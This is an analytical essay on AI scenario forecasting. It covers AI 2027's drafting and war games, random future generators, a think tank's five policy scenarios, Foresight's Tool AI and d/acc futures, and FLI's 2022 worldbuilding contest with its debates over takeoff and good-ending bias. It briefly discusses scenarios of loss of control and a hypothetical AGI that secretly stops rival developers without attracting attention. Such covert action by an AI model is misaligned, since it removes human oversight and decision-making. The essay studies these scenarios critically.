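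Adding detail causes a separate error. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice, then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

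Some psychologists object that the participants may have taken "probable" in an everyday sense, closer to "fitting the description", which would make their answer reasonable. To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would rather bet on for a $10 prize. The error rate fell, but 56 per cent still picked the worse bet. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements on a scale, 36 per cent made the mistake.

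Their tests on forecasts are closer to what scenario writers do. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates estimated the chances of events in 1983. Half of them judged a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The other half judged an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent.

That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent. The second group's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high,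 although the combined scenario could only happen if the suspension did.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first estimate raises the second. Lifland's reviewers had to judge the chance of an outcome given the earlier stages, which is the first kind of judgment. The conditional question therefore suits the way people think, provided they remember afterwards that it was conditional.

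The two researchers thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set limits on its probability. They warned against using one as the main way to estimate a probability, partly because stories make an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps seem more probable than one that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a story in which a plan works can seem more plausible than a story about any one of the fifty ways it could fail, even if failure is more likely overall.

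None of this refutes Lifland's claim, because a writer can find and fix a gap in her thinking and then believe the repaired story more than she should. The experimenters didn't measure whether their participants understood anything better, and the workshop's published results don't include how much anyone's beliefs changed. Organisers could ask for each person's probabilities before the writing starts and again at the end. In between, everyone could sketch a second story with the opposite outcome. Reading two other people's scenarios may already provide some of the same benefit, if the three writers disagree enough.

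### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote the best-known scenario forecast, *AI 2027*, using all of these ingredients for much longer than an afternoon. *AI 2027* also claims more for the method than Tversky and Kahneman would allow. According to its introduction, describing the whole picture can lead the writers to notice questions they had neglected and to realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought.

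Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the scenario by themselves for a couple of months before Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Dean joined them. Kokotajlo estimates that it took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. The first one they finished was the "race" ending, which goes badly. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises and revised it several times. Scott Alexander, who joined last, rewrote the prose to make it more engaging.

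"Best guess" turned out to be ambiguous. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029, 9 per cent in 2030 and 7 per cent in 2031, her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2031, when the total passes 50 per cent. Two people with these beliefs could fill in "year X" on the Curve form four years apart, one giving the most likely year and the other the median, and end up at different places on Kokotajlo's wall.

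When the writers reached 2027 in the story, they paused to run war games and took ideas from them, including the lie detectors. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but decided against it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the game as a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people that they have run more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

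The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it considers it the last one that comes near a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few escalate to a world war. The games show a range of things people might do next that a few authors would struggle to invent. They can't show whether a superhuman coder will exist by April 2027, because players start with one.

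The authors also sent drafts out for comment several times. After the largest round, at the end of December 2024, they spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website. The reviewers they thank by name include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who worries about catastrophic risks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI methods. They kept paying for criticism after publication, offering $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for an argument that would have made them write a substantially different scenario. They offered to bet with anyone who disputed a forecast.

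It is much harder to find out what the reviewers changed, because the credits don't match comments to passages. The authors credit David Abecassis and Lisa Thiergart with early ideas and feedback, and Abecassis also wrote his own alternative branch. Kokotajlo does describe one change made in response to events. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, became law. When that didn't happen, the authors wrote a future with basically no meaningful regulation.

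He also says the authors asked their reviewers, who included congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks, how the 2028 presidential race was shaping up. Nobody knew, so the authors had Vice President Vance win.

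## Choosing scenarios to cover a range of futures

Suppose ten people go to a workshop like Lifland's, and each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will improve quickly and a 40 per cent chance that it will improve slowly. If each writes about the outcome they think most likely, all ten will write about fast progress. The stories may be honest and well argued, but together they leave out slow progress, which every writer thinks is 40 per cent likely.

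Coverage is how well a set of stories spans the possibilities. Three crude stories about fast, slow and stalled progress could have better coverage than ten polished ones about fast progress. Coverage matters most to someone testing a plan. For example, a government might draft emergency powers that begin on the day a company announces AGI. The plan might work in all ten stories but fail if AGI arrives too gradually for anyone to announce it.

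Contest winners may not cover a range of futures either. Judges score each entry separately against the same criteria, so the winners tend to share the qualities that score well. A contest can also exclude some futures from the start, as FLI did in 2022 by requiring a good outcome. Judges could choose for variety, but they would sometimes have to pick a worse entry on a neglected subject over a better one.

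AI Impacts wanted its vignettes to cover a range of futures, but it had no systematic method for choosing them. It generally includes a story in its catalogue if enough of the story is plausible or "correctly evocative". It judges each story individually, so this test doesn't ensure that the catalogue covers the range.

### Drawing futures at random

In its call for the June 2021 workshop, AI Impacts suggested "this random future generator" to people who wanted help getting started. This was almost certainly the "Generate Future" button that Kokotajlo had built a year earlier with fellow researcher Asya Bergal. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which accompanied the button, lists more than forty things that might happen before advanced AGI and would matter for AI safety or policy. They include better chips and persuasion tools, drugs that make scientists more productive,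 a Snowden-style leak from an AI project and the sudden destruction of a chip factory.

The user enters a probability for each possibility and clicks a button, which generates a future by including each possibility with the probability entered for it. Users short of time can use Kokotajlo's own probabilities. He spent a few seconds on each.

Kokotajlo thought drawing events at random was less biased than arranging a story's past to suit its outcome, and he doubted that he could pick randomly in his head. When the button produced futures that struck him as too crazy, he concluded that his probabilities were too high. A writer who gives each of forty possibilities a modest-looking 30 per cent chance will get about twelve of them in a typical future.

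The button draws each possibility independently. The list has one entry for rapid improvement in chips and another for stagnation. If a user gives them probabilities of 40 and 30 per cent, 12 per cent of the futures will contain both. Kokotajlo calls this a major limitation. He tells users to redo any future that seems silly, or to choose between contradictory results by flipping a coin or by looking at what else came up.

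Because it draws events independently, the button also generates too few futures in which everything goes wrong at once. Users are less likely to spot this error, and redoing silly results won't fix it, because they never see the missing futures. Suppose a writer gives a major war, an economic slump and a slowdown in research a 20 per cent chance each. If the three are drawn independently, they occur together in 0.8 per cent of futures. But wars cause slumps, and both can slow research. If a slump has a 60 per cent chance once there is a war, and a slowdown has a 70 per cent chance once there are both, the right figure is 8.4 per cent, about ten times as high.

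One way to cover a range of futures is to vary a cause and work out its effects. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on LessWrong, branches on how fast takeoff goes once AI systems become superhuman at coding, so everything that depends on that speed can change with it.

Kokotajlo suggests another method, in which the user enters the chance of each event in the next five years, generates those five years, changes the probabilities in light of what happened, and repeats. He used random numbers to decide whether AGI arrived each year. In one future he wrote this way, the first five years brought better chips, widespread automation and worse public debate. The second draw included tools for understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. Kokotajlo explained these as a result of the automation. In the story, a study found that self-driving cars were slightly more likely to run over black and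 Hispanic people, and politicians demanded to know why. AGI came in 2029. Chance picked the events, but Kokotajlo supplied the causes and the new probabilities, so the future still reflected many of his assumptions.

Even a perfect scenario generator would only reproduce its user's beliefs. If the user gives an event a 2 per cent chance, there is about an 82 per cent chance that ten random scenarios will all leave it out. Anyone who wants a small set of stories to include an unlikely but important future has to add it deliberately.

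### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, deliberately chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which tells five stories for policymakers, each with two endings. The centre's staff considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because they wanted readers to take each possibility seriously.

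They used morphological analysis, in which planners list the main features of a situation, list the values each feature can take, and examine the combinations. The team began in August 2024 and drew up 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. They then cut the list to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. A global recession went because it acts on AI mainly through the supply of money, and job losses went because they depend largely on what AI systems can do. The nine survivors became yes-or-no questions:

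- Can AI agents reliably do common tasks from low- to average-paid desk jobs?
- Can AI agents make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does a method exist for aligning systems too capable for humans to check?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
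- Can anyone download a very large model?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits on AI development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team looked for pairs and triples of answers that they could rule out, so that they didn't have to judge all 512 sets one by one. Each pair ruled out removes 128 sets. For example, they ruled out an arms race without AI that speeds up AI research, because they doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a national security priority. Taken at face value, the four rules that the Centre describes cut the 512 sets to 210.

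The team based some of these rules on usefulness. It left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. Two of the four rules apply only to futures in which AI does not speed up AI research. These slower futures make up half of the original 512 combinations but only 42, or a fifth, of the remaining 210. These counts are not probabilities, but the rules left writers with proportionally fewer slow futures to turn into stories.

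Another rule discards futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, America's lead over China is under a year, and no international agreement exists. If the leading developer is American, those answers contradict each other. But a Chinese developer two years ahead of all its rivals would produce the same answers. The rule therefore also excludes a large Chinese lead, and the Centre doesn't explain why.

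The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, merging those whose differences would not change a decision. Narratives with similar beginnings shared the same opening until an event separated them. The Centre also estimated how fast the largest training run would grow in each scenario, with growth slowing over time.

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending | Assumed yearly growth of the largest training run, before slowing |
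|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | Silicon Blackmail | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | Unstable Pause | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | Hot War | Multipolar World | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | Loss of Control | 3.5 times |

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct industry affiliations. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions that November, where the team asked them what was implausible and what was missing. Their feedback added a story to the set, whereas critics in an AI Impacts workshop could only improve existing ones. The first version of Arms Race assumed that state-backed competition would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense rivalry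 was also possible, so the team wrote an ending for each.

But they could add only what occurred to them, and they were familiar with the earlier scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both in the group, and the team had used *What 2026 looks like* for early ideas about which parameters to track.

The range proved useful when the Centre for Future Generations compared its scenarios with the EU's AI Act. Its staff found that many of the risks and opportunities in the scenarios, including those for defence, jobs and the environment, fall outside the Act.

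### What two axes leave out

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios on a chart. The vertical axis is the speed of AI progress, and the horizontal axis is how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. Progress is fast if automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off into narrower systems. Development is centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several competitors. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are "not precisely defined" and the positions approximate. The team had already chosen the scenarios using nine questions, and the chart is a guide to them. Starting from the two axes would have led to a different set of scenarios.

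The chart's two axes, speed and centralisation, miss some of the differences between stories. The Centre gives the two endings of Take-off identical scores for the automation of AI research from 2029 onwards, so they have the same speed. They differ in whether humans stay in control, and the chart has no axis for that. It also has no axis for war, which separates the endings of Arms Race. Each of the four combinations of fast or gradual with centralised or decentralised could therefore include both a peaceful story and a catastrophic one.

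The chart and the nine questions both leave out some futures. The Centre considers a future without disruption unlikely and wrote no scenario in which AI changes little. The team also chose to leave out most day-to-day disruption, so the ten endings could help a policymaker test a treaty but would be little help in deciding what a secondary school should do.

### Two futures fixed in advance

Foresight Institute chose the two scenarios in *AI Pathways* because people often mentioned them in debates but rarely worked them out in detail. In "Tool AI", people build powerful, controllable systems with limited ability to act on their own, and get many of the benefits they had expected from AGI. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration, people speed up technologies that protect communities and spread power. Foresight Institute describes each scenario as "plausible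 given specific conditions".

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two futures set in the period up to 2035 and presents them as starting points for criticism rather than predictions. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, using interviews and several rounds of comments on drafts. The project credits 13 contributors for each future, with no overlap. The contributors to the d/acc future include Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term. Experts who know an idea well can make it concrete, but they may not be the people most likely to find it implausible.

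The d/acc scenario includes solar and battery systems that can disconnect from a failing grid, and local container farms as a back-up for large-scale agriculture. After publication, one commenter objected that batteries able to last for days were still prohibitively expensive, and that growing food under artificial light was very inefficient. Foresight Institute arranged for forecasters on Metaculus to estimate the chances of milestones in each scenario, and those questions stay open until 2030.

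These two futures can't cover the whole range, and they aren't mutually exclusive. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI" and discusses how to combine them. They still add much more to the range of published stories than another story about a race would, since most published stories, in the Foresight Institute's view, concentrate on a few well-known paths.

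### A stall and a restart

In one invented future, AI progress stalls in 2028, when larger training runs stop producing better models, and resumes in 2033, when someone finds a better training method. In those five years, companies lay off safety staff, a parliament drops its AI bill, and chips get cheaper and more plentiful. The new method can therefore run on far more hardware than existed in 2028, and AI improves faster than it would have without the stall.

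The basic version of the random generator might give a writer pieces of this future, but not the order of events. Its list includes a surplus of hardware that better software could use, and a single entry for changes in investment that covers both a rush towards AGI and a rush away from it. The five-year version can put the stall before the restart. If the writer gives a stall in the first period a 25 per cent chance, and a restart in the second a 50 per cent chance when there has been a stall, one future in eight will contain both on average. A set of ten draws would then have about a one-in-four chance of not including this future.

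The Centre's set includes a stall in AI progress and a restart. In Plateau, progress levels off during 2026 because developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In the ending called A Bright Winter, a fictional company's last huge training run disappoints, and AI becomes a modest, useful tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the same run succeeds in mid-2027, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers break that model's safeguards by December, and hackers use it to overwhelm small companies and local governments.

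That stall lasts about a year, which is too short for parliaments to lose interest or safety teams to disband. AI systems kept improving through 2026, so a writer today would also have to set it later. Writers could not have arrived at a longer stall by answering the nine questions, because the answers don't include dates. The answer is the same whether AI research is automated in 2029 without a pause or in 2039 after a decade of failure.

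Adding a stall to AI Pathways would test its Tool AI scenario. In 2032, the stalled world might look much like Tool AI, with many specialised systems and no AGI. But people in the stalled world have built only tools because they failed to build anything else, so when a new method arrives in 2033, they have no reason to leave it alone. People in Tool AI do have a reason, because they chose to build tools.

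A commenter on the Foresight Institute launch post was surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, since a ban on AI agents had won only one of 39 votes in a survey he ran. One of the project's team replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage, and that people could still develop AGI once they were better prepared. The team member added that the reactions might have been very different if the interviewers had described Tool AI as "locked in forever".

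## Requiring a good outcome

Foresight Institute picked two futures and had its own writers develop them. For its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute fixed a few facts about the year 2045 and let anyone who wanted to enter write the rest. The launch post, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, lists seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
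- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The United States, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- There have been difficulties, but no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

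The rules leave a lot open. China has to be powerful in 2045, for example, but a writer can make it a democracy, and at least one entrant did.

In the podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), Aguirre explains that the organisers kept geopolitics close to the present so that entrants would concentrate on AI. This ruled out both a world government and a world split into countless small powers. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, says they chose the year 2045 partly because most people now alive could expect to see it.

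On 21 January 2022, the institute added a note to the launch post saying that it wanted entrants to work out exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power as AGI arrives. Entrants could do this well or badly, but they could not conclude that the world won't avoid these things.

### What the institute hoped to get

The institute hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for its policy work and future projects, to meet collaborators from outside its network, and to improve its messaging.

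The second goal had a precedent. At the 2019 summit, participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, like a doctor's or lawyer's duty to a client. Aguirre says the idea led to two published papers, and he doubts that he would have thought along those lines otherwise. Such an idea can be useful even if the imagined world it came from could never exist, because a legislature could impose the duty on today's assistants.

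The messaging goal depends much more on the imagined world as a whole. The Future of Life Institute worried that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the possibility of harm, however unlikely, and turn against a technology altogether. Telling them the risk can be reduced doesn't help much, since it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need to hear about a benefit, and the institute thought too few people had described what a good future with AGI would contain. It hoped to use descriptions from the winning entries. If those worlds were impossible, the institute would be promoting a future that nobody could bring about.

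### Forty-eight events and a song

An entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. The second was a pair of short stories, each following one person through a day in 2045 in 750 to 1,000 words. The third was a set of answers to 14 questions, each under 250 words except for one on national governments, which could run to 500. The fourth was an original work in a medium other than text, such as art, video or music. The parts had to fit together, so an institution described in the answers might appear in one of the stories.

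A complete entry therefore had 48 events, 24 data points, up to 2,000 words of fiction and up to 3,750 words of answers. Entrants had from 1 January to 15 April to produce it, whereas writers at The Curve had 75 minutes. The number of questions seems to have changed after the launch post, which lists 14. The blogger dw2's published entry, *Timeline to 2045* (2022), and the HARMONIC AGI Team's *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers* both give 13.

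### What the questions take for granted

The first question is how the entrant's world ensured that AGI has "remained safe and controlled, at least so far". The ground rules already require a good outcome, but this question also implies that somebody brought it about. An entrant who thinks alignment will be easy, or that humanity will be lucky, has little to write in a 250-word answer.

It also adds the word "controlled". A benevolent AGI that nobody controls would satisfy all seven ground rules. One entrant, Rebecca Rapple, imagined a similar AGI called TAI, which connects to nearly every human brain and is not directly under human control, according to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. She still reached the final, so the questions pushed entrants towards certain answers but did not require them.

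Another question is how the world avoided major AI arms races and wars. The rules exclude major wars but don't mention arms races. Two powers could spend twenty years racing to build better military AI without fighting, and "steady, if uneasy" would fairly describe the result. An entrant who believes that this kind of deterrence will keep the peace has to dispute the premise that arms races were avoided before answering the question.

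The form also required a major problem that AI has solved, as well as a new social institution and a new technology other than AI that had "played an important role". The question about how countries had changed the way they govern new technologies included the words "if any", so an entrant could answer that they hadn't. The question about the new institution had no such wording, so someone who thinks that existing courts, parliaments and regulators would be enough had to invent a body anyway. If all 20 finalists include a new institution, that reflects the form's requirement, though the kind of institution each team chose can still be revealing.

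The institute didn't ask entrants for a major problem that AI had caused, but some of its questions discouraged entirely cheerful answers. Entrants had to name human rights that Americans enjoyed more securely in 2045 than in 2022 and others they enjoyed less securely, then do the same for a second country. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, and say whether wealth had become more or less equal. The questions for The Curve left out nearly all of this. However, the institute didn't ask who built AGI first, how far behind their rivals were, or whether anyone stole it.

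### A number for every year

The timeline made it difficult to jump from the present to a finished future. A writer had to date AGI, which could arrive no later than 2040, and say what happened in the years before and after. An entry that covered only ten of the 24 years was still eligible, though at a disadvantage, so a writer could leave out some years, in principle even those in which AGI appeared.

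In *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), AGI arrives in 2036, when the last prominent sceptic, an Ivy League philosophy professor, admits that it exists. The timeline updates the same few statistics every few years. The share of working-age Americans who neither have nor want a job rises from 38 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2033 and 96 per cent in 2040. Deaths from violence fall from 590,000 in 2022 to 59 in 2045, a figure that looks chosen for effect because it is exactly one ten-thousandth of the first.

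In dw2's timeline, the share of people living in full democracies rises from 9.2 per cent in 2027 to 35.7 per cent in 2032, and reaches 100 per cent in 2041. More than two billion people therefore gain full democracy in the first five years. But up to 2032 the timeline includes a turn to democracy only in Russia and its neighbours, plus a change of regime in North Korea, and those countries have a few hundred million people in total. If dw2 had written only that democracy spread, no reader could have found this gap. A realism critic at an AI Impacts workshop would have caught it, but contest entrants submitted finished work, and the public could comment only on the finalists.

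Listing events is easier than explaining their causes, and a writer who must supply two events for each year and a bright future in 2045 can put a disaster and its remedy in one sentence without explaining why people learned the lesson. In dw2's timeline, AI-driven fake news provokes riots that kill more than 10,000 people in 2023, and the same entry reports greater interest in principles for steering new technology. In 2028, a destructive cyber battle over Taiwan ends with all nations committing more seriously to avoiding another.

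### Writers who couldn't draw

Several commenters on the launch post liked the contest but not the compulsory media piece. One was fairly confident about writing but said they had no talent in other areas and would find the attempt embarrassing. Another doubted that a decent piece was possible in the time available. A third planned to prompt an AI image generator until it produced something passable. A defender of the requirement replied that purely written fiction doesn't draw most people in, and someone else suggested that the institute could hire one illustrator for all the worlds it published.

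Yelizarova presented the contest as open to scientists, policy researchers, digital artists and writers, and few people are good at everything the form demanded. The institute helped people find teammates and offered larger prizes to teams. Aguirre gave the example of a team of five, which would win twice as much as one person. Each member would still get only two-fifths of a solo winner's prize, so the team would have to be two and a half times as likely to win for each member's expected winnings to match those of a solo entrant.

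Entries had about 2.4 authors on average. Namgyal and Hanschke, two doctoral students at Bristol, entered with three people from outside their programme and won a third prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team of researchers from two Cambridge centres won a second prize. Rapple worked alone. These examples don't prove that the media piece brought any of the teams together, and nobody counted the good writers who read the requirements and decided not to enter.

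### Can all seven rules be true at once?

The launch post drew 55 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of them about whether any plausible world could satisfy the rules. One commenter strongly expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, a change so fast and thorough that people living before it can't foresee the result. The rules require AGI to have existed for at least five years by 2045, so on this view superintelligence would have existed for at least three. The commenter expected that by then power would be more concentrated and the world would be unrecognizable, with no room for three familiar powers in an uneasy balance. Even rapid technological progress would be over, because scientists and their machines would already have discovered almost everything.

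A commenter called Czynski went further. He thought that an AGI able to improve itself would take off in months at most, and probably in weeks, and would change every industry at once. He said the rules described "no takeoff at all" and urged entrants to break them.

The seven rules conflict only if superintelligence arrives soon after AGI and overturns everything. The rules don't mention superintelligence, so the objection also depends on a forecast. Someone who expects a ten-year gap between AGI and superintelligence can consistently accept all seven.

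An organiser responsible for the rules replied that they had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". They had kept the rest of the world much as it is in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and didn't claim this was the most probable future. Later contests might start from stranger assumptions. The organiser also noted that forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20 per cent chance that going from AGI to superintelligence would take more than 60 months, and that superintelligence need not mean a singularity.

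That figure supports both sides. A one-in-five chance is enough for a contest that asked for plausible worlds, not probable ones. But it also means the forecasters thought superintelligence would probably exist by the time AGI was five years old, so the organiser's case depends mostly on the last point, that a superintelligence might leave the world recognisable. Another commenter mistook Metaculus for a market in which users tie up their stakes for decades, and dismissed the forecast because he thought they had no incentive to be right. He took that back when the organiser corrected him, but there was still reason to doubt the forecast, because Metaculus was less than ten years old and nobody on it had a record of forecasting events decades ahead.

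Varying one thing at a time works well when the other things don't depend on it. But if AGI would upset the balance between America and China, a writer who holds the balance steady has to add another cause that cancels the effect. Aguirre seems to have understood this. On the podcast he admitted to "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world not so different from today's, and said that entrants had to resolve it.

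### Nine per cent a year

Another commenter, who defined slow takeoff by how fast the economy doubles, tried to resolve it with arithmetic. He suggested counting an AI system as AGI once it has raised economic growth to 9 per cent a year, which he reckoned was roughly double the normal rate. If that happens halfway through the eight-year doubling that opens a slow takeoff, the remaining four years and then a two-year doubling must pass before a six-month doubling can start. The table shows the quickest sequence that fits his assumptions.

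| Years after AGI | Stage | Yearly growth | Economy at the end of the stage (1 = when AGI arrived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Second half of the eight-year doubling | 9% | 1.4 |
| 4 to 6 | First two-year doubling | 41% | 2.8 |
| 6 to 6.5 | First half-year doubling | 300% | 5.7 |

The singularity comes after all of this, more than six years after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2040, the stories take place in year five, when the economy is twice as large as it was in 2040 and growing by 41 per cent a year. Such a world could still have nurses, elections and the European Union.

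Czynski answered that growth on this scale would cause massive disruption anyway, especially in geopolitics. He has a point, because the calculation allows more time but doesn't explain why the balance of power would hold. A country that reached 41 per cent annual growth before its rivals would pull far ahead of them.

The defence also relies on a generous definition of AGI. Yelizarova defined it on the podcast as AI at least as good as a human at every task, and Aguirre added that it could do most jobs and that productivity would skyrocket. It is hard to see why such a system would raise growth to only 9 per cent. The five years are also a minimum. *World Building Contest*, one entrant's online working notes, assumes that someone will announce AGI in late 2026, which leaves more than 18 years to account for. The quickest sequence in the table would end long before those years were over,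 so that entrant needs a far slower takeoff or a different explanation.

### An AI that waits to be asked

In the same thread, Kokotajlo worried mainly that writers would reach a good ending by playing on "easy mode", but he also asked whether the institute would accept a looser reading of the rules. In the scenario he proposed, AGI has already developed mature technology, and humans have asked it to release the technology slowly to spare them the shock. The United States, the EU and China have no real power, but they still matter because people want them to and the AGI respects that. People gradually realise that they could delegate decisions to African and South American governments too, so those regions rise.

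A commenter who later became a finalist thought this was exactly the kind of work the institute wanted, and the organiser agreed with most of his comment. He proposed a similar world, in which someone invents an aligned superintelligence and tells it to give humanity 15 per cent economic growth a year for 30 years and to prevent big wars. Even this restrained plan would make the economy about 66 times larger.

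Czynski objected that the first AGI would not be the only one, and that if its owners asked for so little, a second or third developer would build a system with more ambitious goals. Someone else replied that a true AGI should be able to stop rivals from appearing without attracting much attention. If so, the world stays calm because one system secretly decides who may build what. The scenario still formally meets all seven rules, but the balance between the three powers lasts only as long as that system allows it. An honest entrant would have to say so in answering the form's question about where America, the EU and China hold national decision-making power.

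Entrants found other ways to reach a good outcome. One entrant, dw2, accepted the sceptics' timing almost exactly. In that entry, two years after AGI arrives, it improves itself until its IQ is a hundred times higher, then writes teaching material so that people can follow its ideas. By 2044 families take holidays on the Moon, and everyone over ten trains on 72 days a year to keep up basic survival skills. "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, keeps AGI away from practical affairs and has narrower systems remake the world instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast series on the entries.

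The future finalist described another possibility he considered quite likely, in which nobody has solved alignment, takeoff is slow, and disaster comes in 2050. Because the timeline stops in 2045, readers see only five years of better medicine and cheaper energy. He expected judges to mark such an entry harshly for not being aspirational, even though it would obey the last ground rule, which requires only that the future look bright.

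## Whether a required good ending distorts the rest of the story

Kokotajlo had no quarrel with the rule that the future must look bright. Commenting under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, he said he was "totally on board" with it, and wanted the future to appeal to people broadly. He worried about what writers would do to the rest of the story to get there. His argument has three steps:

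1. How well things turn out depends partly on background variables, which people can't really influence. His examples were the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of warning shots (accidents that frighten people into acting before a worse one happens).
2. Writers who have to reach a good 2045 will give these variables whatever values make that easiest, even if other values are more probable.
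3. People who use the stories as targets will then fail, because the real world won't have those values.

He compared the contest to asking people, in January 2020, for optimistic stories about COVID in which few people die and the economy barely suffers. Writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly, masks and vaccines more effective, and the public more willing to obey lockdowns. A government that based its plans on those stories might order lockdowns that did a lot of economic and psychological harm but were too weak to control the virus.

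An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without a lockdown, and a lockdown halves that to 1.5. After ten rounds of infection, 100 new cases have become almost 5,800. In an optimistic story, each person would infect only 1.8 others without a lockdown, so the same lockdown cuts that to 0.9, and the 100 cases shrink to 35.

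Kokotajlo's remedy was to make writers depict a realistic world first, then a series of actions that steer it to a good ending. Setting the variables to "easy mode" to get there is cheating, but having characters do something extremely difficult is not, because people can still usefully aim for it.

### Twenty-four futures out of 31

Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, she gives a good outcome an 80 per cent chance, and if it is hard, only 10 per cent. In 100 futures, she should expect these results:

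| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Alignment hard | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The writer still thinks alignment is probably hard. But the contest excludes bad futures, and alignment is easy in 24 of the 31 good ones, or about 77 per cent.

That is the result if she picks a good future at random. An entrant is more likely to look for the most plausible good future, which for this writer will always have easy alignment. If 20 finalists shared her beliefs and chose this way, all 20 of their worlds would have easy alignment.

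The size of the shift depends on how much the difficulty of alignment affects the outcome. If researchers and governments could raise the chance of a good outcome with hard alignment from 10 to 40 per cent, easy alignment would account for 24 of 52 good futures, or 46 per cent. So Kokotajlo's first step is most convincing to people who think effort makes little difference if alignment is hard.

The same numbers show how a policy could fail. A government might be choosing between a light plan, in which companies test their own systems, and a strict plan, in which it licenses every large training run. The light plan gives the odds above. The strict plan does slightly worse if alignment is easy, because it delays useful systems and causes disputes with other countries, but much better if alignment is hard.

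| Chance of a good outcome | Light plan | Strict plan |
|---|---|---|
| If alignment is easy | 80% | 70% |
| If alignment is hard | 10% | 35% |
| Overall, if 77% of worlds have easy alignment, as in the stories | 64% | 62% |
| Overall, if 30% do, as the writer believes | 31% | 45.5% |

An official who treated the stories as a fair sample would choose the light plan and expect it to work 64 per cent of the time. According to the writer's own beliefs, it would work 31 per cent of the time, and the official would have turned down a better plan.

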